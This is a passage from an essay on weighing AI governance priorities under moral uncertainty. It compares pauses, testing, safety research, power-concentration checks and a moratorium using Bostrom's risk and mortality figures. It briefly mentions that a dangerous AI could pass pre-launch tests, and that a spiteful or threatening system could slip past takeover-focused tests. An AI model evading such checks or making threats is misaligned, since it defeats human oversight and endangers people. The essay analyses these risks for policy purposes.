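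These results show how much the method can matter, but they are weak evidence about where money should go. The projects are invented, and the researchers chose default values partly because those values gave intuitive rankings. The tool also divides a budget among causes, whereas a launch happens once for everyone, so the closest equivalent to dividing it is a compromise over its date or conditions.

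In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that gives across causes, with a model that it says includes uncertainty about time discounting, attitudes to risk, AI and how to combine ethical views. Donors can explore the results through a short quiz called the Donor Compass. Rethink Priorities defends such models by arguing that people's unstated models are probably no better, and that writing assumptions down lets others test them. That is a good reason to publish a model, but not to trust its recommendations before others have tested it.

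### Which priorities survive the disagreement

If a policy is worthwhile on every plausible view, nobody has to choose a method for handling moral uncertainty. The table compares five candidates.

| Priority | Total view | People alive now | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that causes no delay | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it makes severe suffering less likely |
| A short pause once the system exists | Yes | Yes, while the risk is falling fast | Depends on what rivals do |
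| Testing before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes, if tests cover cruelty and threats |
| Checks on power concentration | Yes | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| A century-long moratorium | Yes, if other dangers are low | No | Depends on who enforces it |

Safety research that doesn't delay AI has the broadest support because nobody dies as a result of waiting. It loses that support if it mainly makes AI systems more capable, or if donors could do more good elsewhere. On a suffering-focused view, it must also not raise the chance of a near miss, in which an almost-aligned AI causes great suffering.

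A short pause can pass the test for people alive now if it comes when safety work is most productive. A 10 percent risk would fall to about 7 percent over the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available, at the rate Bostrom assumes in his multiphase model. A pause of that length needs to lower the risk by only about one percentage point, even in the most demanding row of the break-even table.

Continuing the pause for another year is harder to justify. At Bostrom's next rate of 25 percent a year, the risk falls by a further 1.7 percentage points. Without discounting, the extra year benefits people alive now only if the risk falls by about 2.2 points at his death rate, or about 0.6 at the actual rate, so it is justified for them only at the actual rate. All of this depends on Bostrom's assumption of a burst of early progress, and the case for pausing fails if a less careful rival launches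 first.

Testing can help because it lets developers delay only the systems that need it. Suppose nine systems in ten have a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and the tenth has a 91 percent risk, for an average of 10 percent. With a perfect test, developers could launch the safe systems at once and spend five years lowering the dangerous one's risk to 9 percent. The average risk at launch would fall to 1.8 percent, with an average delay of six months. Even at Bostrom's death rate, people alive now would gain about 100 expected years each.

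Real tests are much less accurate, and a dangerous system could pass them. Tests designed only to detect a takeover could also miss a system that is spiteful or willing to make threats, which matters most on a suffering-focused view.

Checks on power concentration matter to people alive now even if no ruler would kill them. On Bostrom's assumptions, if a group kept life-extending medicine for itself, everyone else would lose 97 percent as many years of life as if they died immediately. On the total view, lasting rule by a small group could waste much of the future's value, and on a suffering-focused view, a sadistic ruler may be the worst danger.

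Support for these checks weakens if they cause delay. An approval process that postponed the launch by a year would have to pass the same break-even test as any other pause, with any reduction in the risk of dictatorship counted as a benefit. A check could also backfire if it stopped developers from correcting a faulty system or gave its enforcers too much power.

A century-long moratorium has much narrower support than a one-year pause. People alive now would each lose about 1,220 expected years of life. If the moratorium lowers the risk from 10 to 1 percent and eight billion people at a time would live on Earth for a million years, maximising expected choiceworthiness favours it when one's credence in the total view exceeds about 1.4 percent. The threshold for the one-year pause is only 0.17 percent. But if other dangers add a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year, they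 cancel the moratorium's whole benefit, even for someone certain of the total view.

People alive now would have much less reason to oppose the moratorium if doctors defeated ageing without superintelligence.
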